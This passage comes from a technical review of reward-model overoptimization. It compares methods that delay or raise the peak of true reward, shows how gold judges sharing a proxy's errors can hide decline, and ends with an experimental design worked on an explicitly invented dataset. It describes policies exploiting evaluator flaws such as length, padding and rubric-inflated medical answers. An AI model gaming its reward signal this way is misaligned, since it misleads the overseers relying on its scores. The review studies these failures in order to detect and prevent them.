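The second component is a drift controller. It tracks each plane's share of the variation in scores and measures the KL divergence of these shares from their starting values. When the divergence exceeds 0.2, the controller reduces the weight of the planes whose shares have grown. If all three shares start equal, the divergence reaches 0.2 once one plane accounts for about 65% of the variation. The controller also strengthens the drift penalty by up to 20 times, so it combines hardening with a constraint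 on the policy.

Umer and colleagues measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, corrected for answer length, with GPT-4 Turbo also serving as the judge. After the third epoch, an 8-billion-parameter evaluator with a single plane gave a win rate of 44.2%. The controller can't act in that case, because one plane always has all the variation. Three planes gave 52.8% with the controller off and 56.5% with it on. Roughly, then, the evaluator accounts for 8.6 points of the improvement and the controller for 3.7.

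The 8.6-point advantage doesn't show whether the new evaluator raised the peak. Umer and colleagues report that training against an ordinary reward model peaked before the third epoch and then got worse, but they don't give the peak score. Part of the advantage could come from comparing the ordinary run after its peak with the new evaluator's run at a later peak.

### What the drift controller adds

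For the controller, they give win rates at every epoch, in percent.

| Evaluator size | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
| 2B | On | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| 8B | Off | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8B | On | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

The initial policy's win rate was about 22.6%, so we can estimate the stretch factor c and the lift factor h. With the 2B evaluator, the controller moved the peak from epoch 2 to epoch 3 and raised it by 2.5 points (c = 1.5, h = 1.09). With the 8B evaluator, it moved the peak from epoch 2 to epoch 4 and raised it by 0.9 points (c = 2, h = 1.03). By epoch 5 the controller's advantage had grown to 10.9 points with the 2B evaluator and 8.7 points with the 8B evaluator, nearly all of it from avoiding the decline.

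Even the small rise in the 8B peak is doubtful. With 805 prompts, a simple win rate near 56% has a standard error of almost 2 points from sampling alone. The drift measurements suggest that results also vary between runs. With the controller off, the 8B run's drift was 0.04 after epoch 2 and 0.11 after epoch 3, well below the threshold of 0.2. Unless drift briefly rose above the threshold between those measurements, the controller would not have acted by then. Yet the runs with and without the controller differed by 2.0 points at epoch 2 and by 3.7 points in the opposite direction at epoch 3.

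The flat win rates at the end may also come partly from the stronger drift penalty, which could have kept the policy from moving.

### Following the evaluator's slope

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need only the evaluator's scores. When the thing being optimized is a list of numbers, such as the dimensions of a robot, a designer can also use gradient ascent, which means calculating the slope of the evaluator's score and changing all the numbers at once in the direction that raises the score fastest.

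Gradient ascent can reach errors that random sampling would almost never find. In a space of N dimensions, a gradient step changes the score about √N times as much as a typical random step of the same length. For a robot controller with 5,126 parameters, that is a factor of 72, and the chance that a random step gains even half as much is below one in 10³⁰⁰.

The evaluator's slope is the true objective's slope plus the slope of the evaluator's error. If the two are at right angles and the error's slope is three times as steep, only a tenth of the gain the evaluator predicts from a small step is real. The same proportion applies to random search that selects by the same score, but random search barely moves, while gradient ascent repeats its steps and soon reaches designs unlike anything in the training data.

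*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in engineering and biology. In offline model-based optimization, the designer has a fixed set of tested designs and can't test new ones during the search. The designer trains an evaluator to predict the test results, then uses gradient ascent to look for a design that the evaluator scores highly. Valid designs often occupy a thin region of the space of possible inputs, so a small overestimate outside that region can lead the search to a useless design.

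The remedy regularizes the evaluator in a way that resembles adversarial training. At each training step, the algorithm takes designs from the data and follows the current evaluator's slope for 50 steps. It then trains the evaluator to lower its scores for the resulting designs, raise its scores for the original designs, and predict the known test results. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the range where the evaluator was trained to score conservatively.

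### True objective against gradient steps

Trabucco and colleagues plotted the true objective against the number of gradient steps. With an ordinary evaluator, it rose to a good value but soon fell, as it does in language models. With the conservative evaluator, it stayed high, so the fall was at least delayed.

These curves show the best of 128 designs according to the true objective, which can hide a decline in the typical design. For the robot controller, the best design at the end of ordinary gradient ascent scored 1.04 on the benchmark's scale, but the median was 0.09. The table gives median scores at the end of the search. The ensemble column uses the mean of several ordinary evaluators.

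| Task | Best design in the data | Ordinary evaluator | Ensemble mean | Conservative evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot controller | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Four-legged robot body (Ant) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Four-legged robot body (D'Kitty) | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| DNA sequence for ribosome loading | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| DNA sequence for protein binding | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
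| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The conservative evaluator did much better on the three robot tasks, where ordinary gradient ascent had gone wrong and produced poor designs. It did worse on protein binding and superconductors, where the ordinary evaluator's median design already beat the best one in the data. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the robot designs had a higher peak during the search.

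The designer sets a limit on how far the evaluator's average score for the designs found by gradient ascent may exceed its average for the original data. On the two tasks that Trabucco and colleagues tested, higher limits made the search more stable. This complicates the explanation, because a higher limit permits more overestimation and should therefore make the search less stable.

*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used gradient ascent on an ordinary evaluator to design DNA sequences that control gene activity. The 95th percentile of true fitness rose sharply and then dropped, but the method still performed well overall. The paper suggests that the distribution of natural sequences or the way the data were divided might explain this, but it doesn't reach a firm conclusion.

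*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) lists three later conservative methods, IOM, ICT and Tri-Mentoring, that also use standard gradient ascent for the final search. These could be compared directly by running each from the same starting designs with the same step size and plotting the median true score at every step. The plots would show whether each evaluator raises the peak or only delays the fall.

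### Higher peak, later decline, or both

In this table, "later decline" includes a gentler fall from a peak at the same step.

| Method | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Bukharin and colleagues) | Later decline | Two to three times as many steps before the gain disappears, with only a small improvement in the best policy |
| Random answers as losers (RRM) | Cannot tell | Comparison mainly of stability |
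| Merging specialized layers, compared with leaving them separate (Fu and Xue) | Cannot tell | Higher peak with six active copies, but the unmerged curve was still rising |
| Rubric dropout, medical (Yang and colleagues) | Cannot tell | Nearly equal peaks, and late gains no larger than the difference between repeated runs |
| Rubric dropout, science (Yang and colleagues) | Later decline | Late gains about three times as large as the gains at the peak |
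| Block dropout (Yang and colleagues) | Cannot tell | Late averages only |
| Multi-dimensional evaluator (Umer and colleagues) | Cannot tell | No peak score for the ordinary reward model |
| Drift controller, 2B evaluator (Umer and colleagues) | Both | Peak 2.5 points higher and one epoch later, in single runs |
| Drift controller, 8B evaluator (Umer and colleagues) | Later decline | Peak two epochs later, with a rise smaller than the sampling error |
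| Conservative objective models (Trabucco and colleagues) | Later decline | True objective stays high over more gradient steps, with mixed final scores |

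## Can the gold evaluator be trusted to show the decline?

Nearly every curve discussed so far depends on a gold evaluator that is itself a learned model. When its scores fall, true reward has usually fallen too. A gold curve that stays flat or keeps rising is weaker evidence that true reward has not declined, because the gold evaluator may reward the same mistakes as the reward model. This matters most for more robust reward models, because the mistakes they still make are the ones a similar gold evaluator is most likely to share.

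### How shared errors hide a decline

Gold reward is true quality plus the gold evaluator's error. If the policy exploits a mistake that only the reward model makes, gold reward falls along with true quality, but if the gold evaluator shares the mistake, exploiting it raises gold reward.

An extension of the earlier toy model shows this. Suppose the baseline evaluator overrates length and flattery, and each does as much harm as length did in the earlier version. The gold judge also overrates length, but not flattery. Hardening stops the evaluator from rewarding flattery but doesn't correct its error about length. If t is the gain in quality before subtracting any harm, the true gain is t − 0.25t² with the baseline and t − 0.125t² after hardening. The gold judge rewards extra length and doesn't subtract its harm, so it scores the gain as 1.25t − 0.125t² with the baseline and 1.25t after hardening.

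| t | Baseline, true | Baseline, gold | Hardened, true | Hardened, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 3.13 | 1.88 | 6.25 |
| 8 | −8.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

Hardening doubles the peak of true reward here, from 1 to 2. But the gold judge shows no decline after hardening, even though the policy has lost all of its true gain by t = 8. A researcher relying on this judge would wrongly conclude that hardening had eliminated overoptimization.

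The gold-and-proxy setup has an extreme version of this problem. The proxy reward model learns from the gold model's labels, so making it larger or training it on more comparisons brings it closer to the gold model, including the gold model's errors. If the proxy were a perfect copy, the policy would be optimizing gold reward directly, and we would not expect gold reward to fall even if true quality did.

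A judge can also create a decline if its bias affects some answers more than others. If a judge always takes 5 points off for a bulleted list, and lists go from 10% to 90% of answers, average gold reward falls by 4 points even if readers don't mind lists. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would only shift its curve by a constant, but that is true only if the bias affects every answer equally. They acknowledge that their test can't rule out a judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also examined the answers themselves.

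### Two judges of the same policies

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a related judge can hide a decline. Their main judge, T5-XXL, shared a model family and preference data with their evaluators. It was also only slightly more accurate on helpful dialogue, judging 71.5% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 69.2% for the largest evaluators.

Eisenstein and colleagues had a second judge, PaLM 2, compare the optimized policies' answers with the initial policy's. PaLM 2 had not seen the preference data and worked from a written prompt. They collected eight judgments for each order of the two answers and took the majority. Both judges favored ensembles over single reward models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning, with win rates that fell as KL divergence grew. They conclude that a judge fine-tuned on the evaluators'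 own preference data can overestimate performance.

This affects the peak heights reported earlier. PaLM 2 was expensive to run, so it scored only policies trained with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. Most of those policies were still improving at the weakest penalty according to T5-XXL's scores, but some of these may already have passed their true peak.

The comparison has a weakness, because the T5-XXL plot shows average reward and the PaLM 2 plot shows win rates. These can move in opposite directions even with a single judge. If 80% of answers score 1 point above the baseline and 20% score 1 point below it, the average gain is 0.6 and the win rate is 80%. If 60% later score 3 points above the baseline and 40% score 2 points below it, the average gain rises to 1.0 but the win rate drops to 60%. Comparing win rates from both judges on the same answers would avoid this problem.

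Training the gold evaluator on separate preference data is not enough to make it independent of the reward model it checks. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on different halves of a dataset and used one to check the other. Both models had the same pretraining, so the check probably understated overoptimization.

In the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, the policies, evaluators and gold judge were all Qwen3 models. The gold judge rated the best policies trained with verdict-only judges above the best trained with Thinking judges, by 135 Elo points with 4B judges and 269 with 14B judges. Those gaps imply win rates of about 69% and 82%. In a follow-up, a larger Qwen3 model compared the same policies and preferred the verdict-only ones in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges,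 or 52.5% overall. Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive, and the larger model used a different rubric. Still, the upper end of the 95% interval is 63%, below both win rates implied by the gold ratings.

They suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on their original model's preferences when they read unfamiliar text. If so, a gold judge and an evaluator from the same family would increasingly agree as the policy moved away from the training data. Comparing the gold judge with the model it was fine-tuned from, on early and late answers from the policy, would test this.

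### Win rates in place of gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies DPO, IPO and SLiC, which train the policy directly on preference data without a separate reward model. The experiments apply these methods to Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. The stand-in for gold reward is GPT-4's judgment of whether the policy's summaries are better than those in the dataset.

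Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Policies with weak penalties often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. GPT-4 is from a different model family and did not supply the training labels, so the decline is unlikely to be an artifact of the gold-and-proxy setup.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the win rates with the reinforcement-learning form, d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This form had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. Because the best-of-n form is also a quadratic in d, the result supports plotting these curves against d but doesn't show which of the two forms is right.

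Win rates distort peak heights because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose the initial policy has a 50% win rate against the reference answers, and two evaluators lead to peaks 1 and 2 points above the reference answers on the Bradley-Terry scale. The win rates at those peaks are 73% and 88%, which are gains of 23 and 38 percentage points, so the lift factor appears to be 1.65 instead of 2. For peaks at 3 and 6 points, the win rates are 95.3% and 99.8%, and the apparent lift factor is only 1.10. A severe decline also looks milder than it is, because a win rate can't go below zero.

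The distortion is small when win rates stay near 50%, so stronger reference answers reduce it. Converting win rates to log-odds or Elo ratings also helps, although at a 99% win rate a few comparisons can change the result a lot.

### Labels and what people want

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that its curves measure only the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from, while labels can also differ from what people want. A labeller may choose an answer that only appears good. The paper's example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that labellers working in a controlled setting may not want the same things as the people who use the model.

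More comparisons or a larger reward model help the evaluator predict the labels, including the mistaken ones. In a synthetic experiment, the gold model's labels count as the truth, so by definition none are mistaken. An evaluator could therefore raise the peak of true reward in the experiment without raising it for real users.

Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, and all of theirs were GPT-3 models. Wolf and colleagues justify using their gold model in place of human labellers because it is much larger. A larger model can be more accurate than the evaluators, but its errors can still be correlated with theirs.

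### Checks against people and correct answers

Agreement between reward models and people varies widely. *DualEval* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating language models, tested two reward models on pairs of answers for which people had chosen a winner. A public reward model picked the same winner as people in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, and a proprietary one did so in 74% and 88%. With only 195 coding pairs, the public model's 57% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The answers were also ordinary ones, so these results are weak evidence of how well either model would judge text from an overoptimized policy.

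*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) measured the beginning of the curve with human ratings. The study took existing texts that several people had rated, gave more weight to those with high proxy scores, and calculated how the average human rating changed. Its formula, d(A + B d) in the notation used here, is the best-of-n form with a = A and b = −B. Coefficients estimated from 30% of the texts predicted the gains on the rest better than simpler baselines did.

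This method could check whether a gold judge gives the right initial slope, but it can't check the decline, because the measurements stop at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and even best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19. Choi and colleagues also caution that a negative B means the gain is slowing, not that it will eventually fall.

Tasks with checkable answers need no gold judge, so errors shared between judges can't explain the decline or the higher peak that Yu and colleagues found in mathematics. But the check is only as reliable as the answer key. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* mentions an incident in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules.

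In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three gold judges from different model families to evaluate answers to open-ended questions: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On individual criteria, the judges' agreement with human graders was close to the agreement between humans. The researchers trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the weak judge's policy peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The stronger judge's policy reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint and was still improving. By this measure, the stronger judge raised the peak as well as delaying any decline.

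The same study also shows how judges from different families can share an error. The three gold judges preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts when they graded medical answers with the rubric, but preferred the initial policy on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The evaluator and the gold judges overlooked many of the same faults because they used the same rubric.

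People may not agree with the verdicts given without a rubric, since the human graders checked only individual criteria. Those verdicts suggest that the stronger judge helped, reducing the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But they compare final policies with initial ones, so they don't show whether either policy had a higher peak earlier in training.

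### Testing a gold judge

Researchers can score every checkpoint with two judges from different model families, at least one of which has no connection to the evaluator's training data or rubric. If the judges' scores peak at different checkpoints, at least one judge is wrong. Agreement is less informative because judges can share the same errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong training judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Both judges come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show how similar the mistakes are across model families.

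Human ratings are most useful for comparing a checkpoint at the peak with one well past it. Raters can compare the two checkpoints' answers to the same prompts, in random order and without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a 60% preference for the peak answers would clearly confirm a decline. Researchers should do this for the hardened policy even if its gold curve is flat, using a late checkpoint in place of the post-peak one. The sample should include prompts on which the model judges agree, because an error they all share won't show up as a disagreement.

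Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. The policy answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in gold reward. The gap may help locate a peak, but it doesn't measure the peak's height or account for anything the rubric leaves out.

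Known exploits are easy to track. Plotting average length, the share of answers with lists, and the amount of copied text alongside gold reward shows whether a rise in reward coincides with a change in style. A more direct test is to pad good answers with empty sentences and score them again. If both the evaluator and the gold judge score the padded versions higher, they share the error.

Reading the answers can reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. Neither a judge nor a person can detect this repetition by comparing only two stories for one prompt. In Yang and colleagues' science runs without dropout, every answer late in training reached the length limit. Truncated answers may therefore account for part of the fall in gold reward, in which case a different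 limit would change the curve.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to the judge used in training. Because researchers know which biases the policy will be rewarded for exploiting, they can check whether gold reward falls when the policy exploits them.

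## What experiment would tell the two apart?

A decisive experiment would change only the evaluator, follow every policy past its peak in gold reward, and repeat this with enough evaluators to estimate intervals for the stretch factor c and the lift factor h. None of the experiments described so far does all three.

### The design in order

1. Choose one initial policy, one set of test prompts, one optimizer and the gold judges, and keep them the same for every evaluator. The learning rate should stay constant, because a schedule that decays over a planned number of steps makes long and short runs differ at the same step.
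2. Train at least five baseline evaluators and five hardened ones. Eisenstein and colleagues provide a template with their 25 reward models per task and size. Because models from the same pretraining run share errors, the 25 are worth less than 25 independent evaluators.
3. In reinforcement learning, train at least two policies against each evaluator, to separate luck in policy training from differences between evaluators. Best-of-n needs no policy training, and one pool of answers serves every evaluator.
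4. Measure gold reward, proxy reward and KL divergence at closely spaced points.
5. Continue each run until gold reward has clearly fallen, for example by a fifth of the gain. If the budget runs out first, report the curve as censored, with its highest gold reward as a lower bound on the peak.

The experiment needs to repeat the reward-model training as well as the policy training. Coste and colleagues averaged their main reinforcement-learning curves over three PPO seeds, but every seed used the same five reward models. The spread between those runs shows how much the results vary with the PPO seed, but not how much they would change with a new set of reward models.

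*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes that a fitted ceiling on reinforcement learning performance is unreliable unless the run is long enough for performance to level off. It instead uses the performance at a reference amount of compute and the local slope. Both measures would also be useful for an overoptimization curve that is cut off before it peaks.

### Score scale and learning speed

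A hardened evaluator may give a narrower range of scores, so a fixed KL penalty would restrain the policy more. With half the spread, the policy stops at a quarter of the KL, as calculated earlier. If gold reward peaks at 25 nats under both evaluators, a policy that stops at 50 nats with the baseline evaluator ends well past the peak, while one that stops at 12.5 nats with the hardened evaluator never reaches it.

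The simplest remedy is to train without a KL penalty, as Gao and colleagues did in most of their runs. If researchers keep the penalty, they can rescale the reward models' scores to the same spread and train at several penalty strengths. Choosing one penalty per reward model by its final gold reward, as Coste and colleagues did for their main PPO plots, compares the final policies fairly but doesn't locate the peaks.

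Narrow scores can also slow learning even when there is no penalty. Policy-gradient updates depend on differences between the scores of answers that the policy writes. If those differences are small, the gradients are small and the policy changes slowly, even though the direction of each update is no better. Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor applied to every score, but they can't restore differences that the evaluator has shrunk only among common answers.

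In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly. They made it by taking the gold reward and shrinking the differences between answers while preserving their order. After they put all the reward models on a common scale, the variance of this model's scores for the initial policy's answers was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models. Gold reward rose much more slowly in training with this model than with less accurate ones, so a comparison after a fixed number of epochs would rank the perfectly accurate model below them.

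Plotting against measured KL removes much of this problem. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate evaluators typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL, even when they took more steps.

### A control that only slows the optimizer

Researchers can test whether the analysis can detect a pure delay by creating one: they keep the original evaluator, halve the learning rate, and run for at least twice as many steps. Gold reward plotted against steps should then peak about twice as late and at the same height, so c should be near 2 and h near 1. The slowed and original curves should coincide when plotted against distance, with both factors near 1.

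If the estimate of h for this control is clearly different from 1, the likely explanations are that the analysis is biased or that slowing the optimizer changed which policies it finds. Plotting gold reward against distance helps to tell these apart, because different policies should change much of the curve and not only the estimated maximum.

Changing the batch size would be a poor way to slow the optimizer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that training with larger batches raised reward more slowly but to a higher plateau. Allowing longer answers had the same effect. Either change would raise the maximum reward as well as delay it, so the control could not isolate the effect of slower optimization.

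Another control tests whether the analysis can detect a real rise in the peak of true reward. Researchers add a known flaw to the original evaluator, such as a bonus for a phrase that the gold judge dislikes, and treat removing the bonus as the hardening. If the policy exploits the bonus before true reward peaks, removing it should raise the peak. If the analysis detects no rise here, it is probably too imprecise to detect one elsewhere.

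### Noise inflates the peak

The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, because luck helps determine which one is highest. This error grows with the number of checkpoints near the peak. Suppose that the true peak height is 0.5 and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05. With four checkpoints at about that height, the highest measurement averages 0.55, and with eight it averages 0.57. The slowed optimizer spends twice as many steps near the peak, so measuring every 100 steps would give it eight such checkpoints instead of four and make its peak look about 4% higher, even though the true peaks are equal. A broad, flat peak under a hardened evaluator would be overestimated in the same way.

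To estimate the peak gold reward, the experiment should select the best checkpoint on half of the prompts and measure its gold reward on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that, on average, the ordinary maximum never underestimates the true maximum and this kind of cross-validation never overestimates it. Cross-validation can underestimate it because half of the prompts may select the wrong checkpoint. Reporting both estimates shows how much the choice of estimator matters. The design also needs several evaluators and policies, because splitting the prompts does not remove chance variation in training.

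### Stretch, lift or plateau

Khatri and colleagues separated a similar pair of effects in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Their reward came from checking answers, and their stable runs rose toward a ceiling instead of declining. They fitted reward R against compute C with

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. If two curves share R₀ and B, the ratio of their C_mid values is the stretch factor, and the ratio of their A − R₀ values is the lift factor.

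Khatri and colleagues found both kinds of change. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the margin of about ±0.02 that they estimated from three repeated runs. Several other techniques that developers expect to raise peak performance mainly changed the pace. When they removed one component at a time from their final recipe, most versions had similar ceilings, so they gave every version the same ceiling A and refitted the curves to compare pace alone. This resembles assuming h = 1.

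Overoptimization needs formulas that can fall as well as rise. Let H and D be the height and location of the baseline's peak, let u = d/(cD), and let g(u) be the common shape, which is 2u − u² for best-of-n and u(1 − ln u) for reinforcement learning. Researchers can then fit the hardened curve in three ways:

- **Stretch only:** R = H g(u)
- **Stretch and lift:** R = hH g(u)
- **Plateau:** R = hH g(u) up to u = 1, and R = hH beyond it

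The model with both stretch and lift will always fit at least as well as stretch alone, because it has an extra coefficient. A fairer comparison is to fit all three models at small distances and test their predictions at larger ones, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows why this is necessary, because a formula that levels off and one that keeps rising both fitted its training range well. The paper also fitted both formulas through step 200 and compared their predictions through step 350.

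### An invented data set

Suppose researchers try two ways of making a reward model more robust, ensembling and regularization. They train five reward models with each method and five baselines, then use a gold judge to score the best-of-n answers each one selects. The table gives the average gain in gold score.

| n | Distance d | Baseline | Ensemble | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
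| 6 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.21 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

The researchers fit the first five rows, up to about 6 nats, and hold out the last two. For the baseline, least squares gives R = d(1.335 − 0.445d), which peaks at d = 1.335/(2 × 0.445) = 1.50, where R = 1.335²/(4 × 0.445) = 1.00. The same calculation gives a peak of 1.30 at d = 2.20 for the ensemble and 1.05 at d = 2.21 for the regularized evaluator.

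They then compare the three models. This example keeps the baseline's fit fixed when fitting the hardened curves to keep the arithmetic short, but a full analysis would fit both together. Errors are root-mean-square differences between predictions and measurements.

| Evaluator | Model | c | h | Error on fitted rows | Error on held-out rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Stretch only | 1.34 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
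| Ensemble | Stretch and lift | 1.46 | 1.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble | Plateau | 1.45 | 1.29 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Regularized | Stretch only | 1.42 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Regularized | Stretch and lift | 1.47 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Regularized | Plateau | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The plateau model fits the first five rows about as well as the model with stretch and lift, but it doesn't predict the later decline. For the ensemble, stretch alone fails even on the fitted rows, because it can't exceed the baseline's peak.

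The held-out rows also support a small lift for the regularized evaluator. But this comparison uses averages over five evaluators, and another five might give a different height. All the points on a best-of-n curve come from the same answers and evaluators, so they can lie close to a smooth curve even when its height is uncertain. The intervals must therefore come from the variation between evaluators, and the researchers fit each evaluator's curve separately.

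| Condition | Peak heights | Peak locations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95, 0.98, 1.00, 1.02, 1.06 | 1.44, 1.47, 1.50, 1.53, 1.56 |
| Ensemble | 1.21, 1.26, 1.31, 1.34, 1.40 | 2.10, 2.15, 2.20, 2.24, 2.29 |
| Regularized | 0.94, 1.01, 1.05, 1.10, 1.17 | 2.08, 2.16, 2.21, 2.26, 2.34 |

Since h is a ratio, they compare average log heights and convert the difference back to a ratio. The ensemble's average log height is 0.263 above the baseline's, with a standard error of 0.031 and a 95% t-interval of ±0.073. This gives h = 1.30, with an interval from 1.21 to 1.40. The same method gives c = 1.46, with an interval from 1.40 to 1.54, so the ensemble's peak is both higher and later.

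For the regularized evaluator, c is 1.47, with an interval from 1.39 to 1.56, so the peak is clearly later. But h is 1.05, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with anything from a 5% lower peak to a 16% higher one, including no change in height. Regularization therefore delays the decline, but its effect on the best attainable policy is unresolved.

Showing that there is no important lift requires a narrower interval. The researchers could decide in advance that a change under 5% is unimportant and require the whole interval to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. With this much variation, they would need about 16 evaluators per condition and an estimate very close to 1.

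### A check without a formula

Splitting the prompts gives a second estimate of peak height that doesn't depend on the fitted shape. Suppose the regularized evaluator's gains on the two halves are as follows.

| Distance d | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 2.50 | 1.02 | 1.06 |

In the first half, the peak is at d = 2.00, where the second half's value is 1.01. In the second half, the peak is at d = 2.50, where the first half's value is 1.02. Averaging these two values gives a peak height of 1.015. If the baseline peaks at d = 1.50 in both halves, its height is 1.01. The estimated lift, which is the ratio of the two heights, is then 1.00. Using the highest averages in the full table, 1.04 and 1.01, would have given 1.03. The lower estimate supports leaving the verdict open.

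Researchers can also compare the distances at which two curves reach the same gold reward while rising. If one curve is purely a stretched version of the other, the ratio of these distances equals the ratio of their peak locations. The baseline reaches 0.86 at d = 0.98, and the ensemble reaches it at d = 0.95 by interpolation, a ratio of 0.97. But the ensemble peaks at 1.46 times the baseline's distance, so its curve is not simply a stretched version of the baseline's. The regularized evaluator reaches 0.86 at about d = 1.30, a ratio of 1.32, which is much closer to the ratio of its peak location to the baseline's.

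### The cost of reaching the peak

The compute needed for best-of-n grows quickly, because each further nat of KL multiplies n by about 2.7. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours on A100 GPUs to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. At that rate, the 60,000 answers per prompt in the invented experiment would take about 3,400 GPU-hours. The researchers could reuse the answers and their gold scores for all 15 evaluators, so they would only have to add each evaluator's own scores.

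Measuring a peak at 16 nats would require about 24 million answers per prompt, or about 1.35 million GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. Using 100 prompts would reduce this to 135,000 GPU-hours but make the averages noisier. Best-of-n is therefore practical only for peaks up to roughly 10 nats.

Reinforcement learning is the better choice for peaks at higher KL, and it is necessary for claims about trained policies. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so reaching four times the KL takes only about twice as many steps. Most of the compute goes to repeated runs. Two conditions with five evaluators each and two policies per evaluator require 20 runs, not counting the slowed-optimizer control. Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 GPU-hours for individual experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 20 runs of that size would take 320,000 GPU-hours. A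 smaller policy that writes short answers would need much less compute for the full design.

The option that needs the least compute is to reweight stored answers, as Aouad and colleagues did with exponential tilting. They calculated the weighted gold reward and the KL divergence exactly within each prompt's pool of answers. Researchers can trace an approximate frontier for every evaluator by changing how strongly the weights favor high proxy scores. This requires no policy training, so it is a good way to screen many kinds of hardening.

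Reweighting S stored answers per prompt can't produce a KL above ln S, which is 9.0 nats for 8,192 answers, and the estimates become unreliable before that. At a KL of K nats, the weights are as concentrated as if they were spread equally over S/e^K answers. With 8,192 stored answers, that is about 20 at 6 nats and fewer than three at 8. Reaching 16 nats would require at least 8.9 million stored answers per prompt. Reweighting also can't reveal exploits that are absent from the stored answers, so an evaluator that does well in this test still needs a reinforcement-learning run past its peak.
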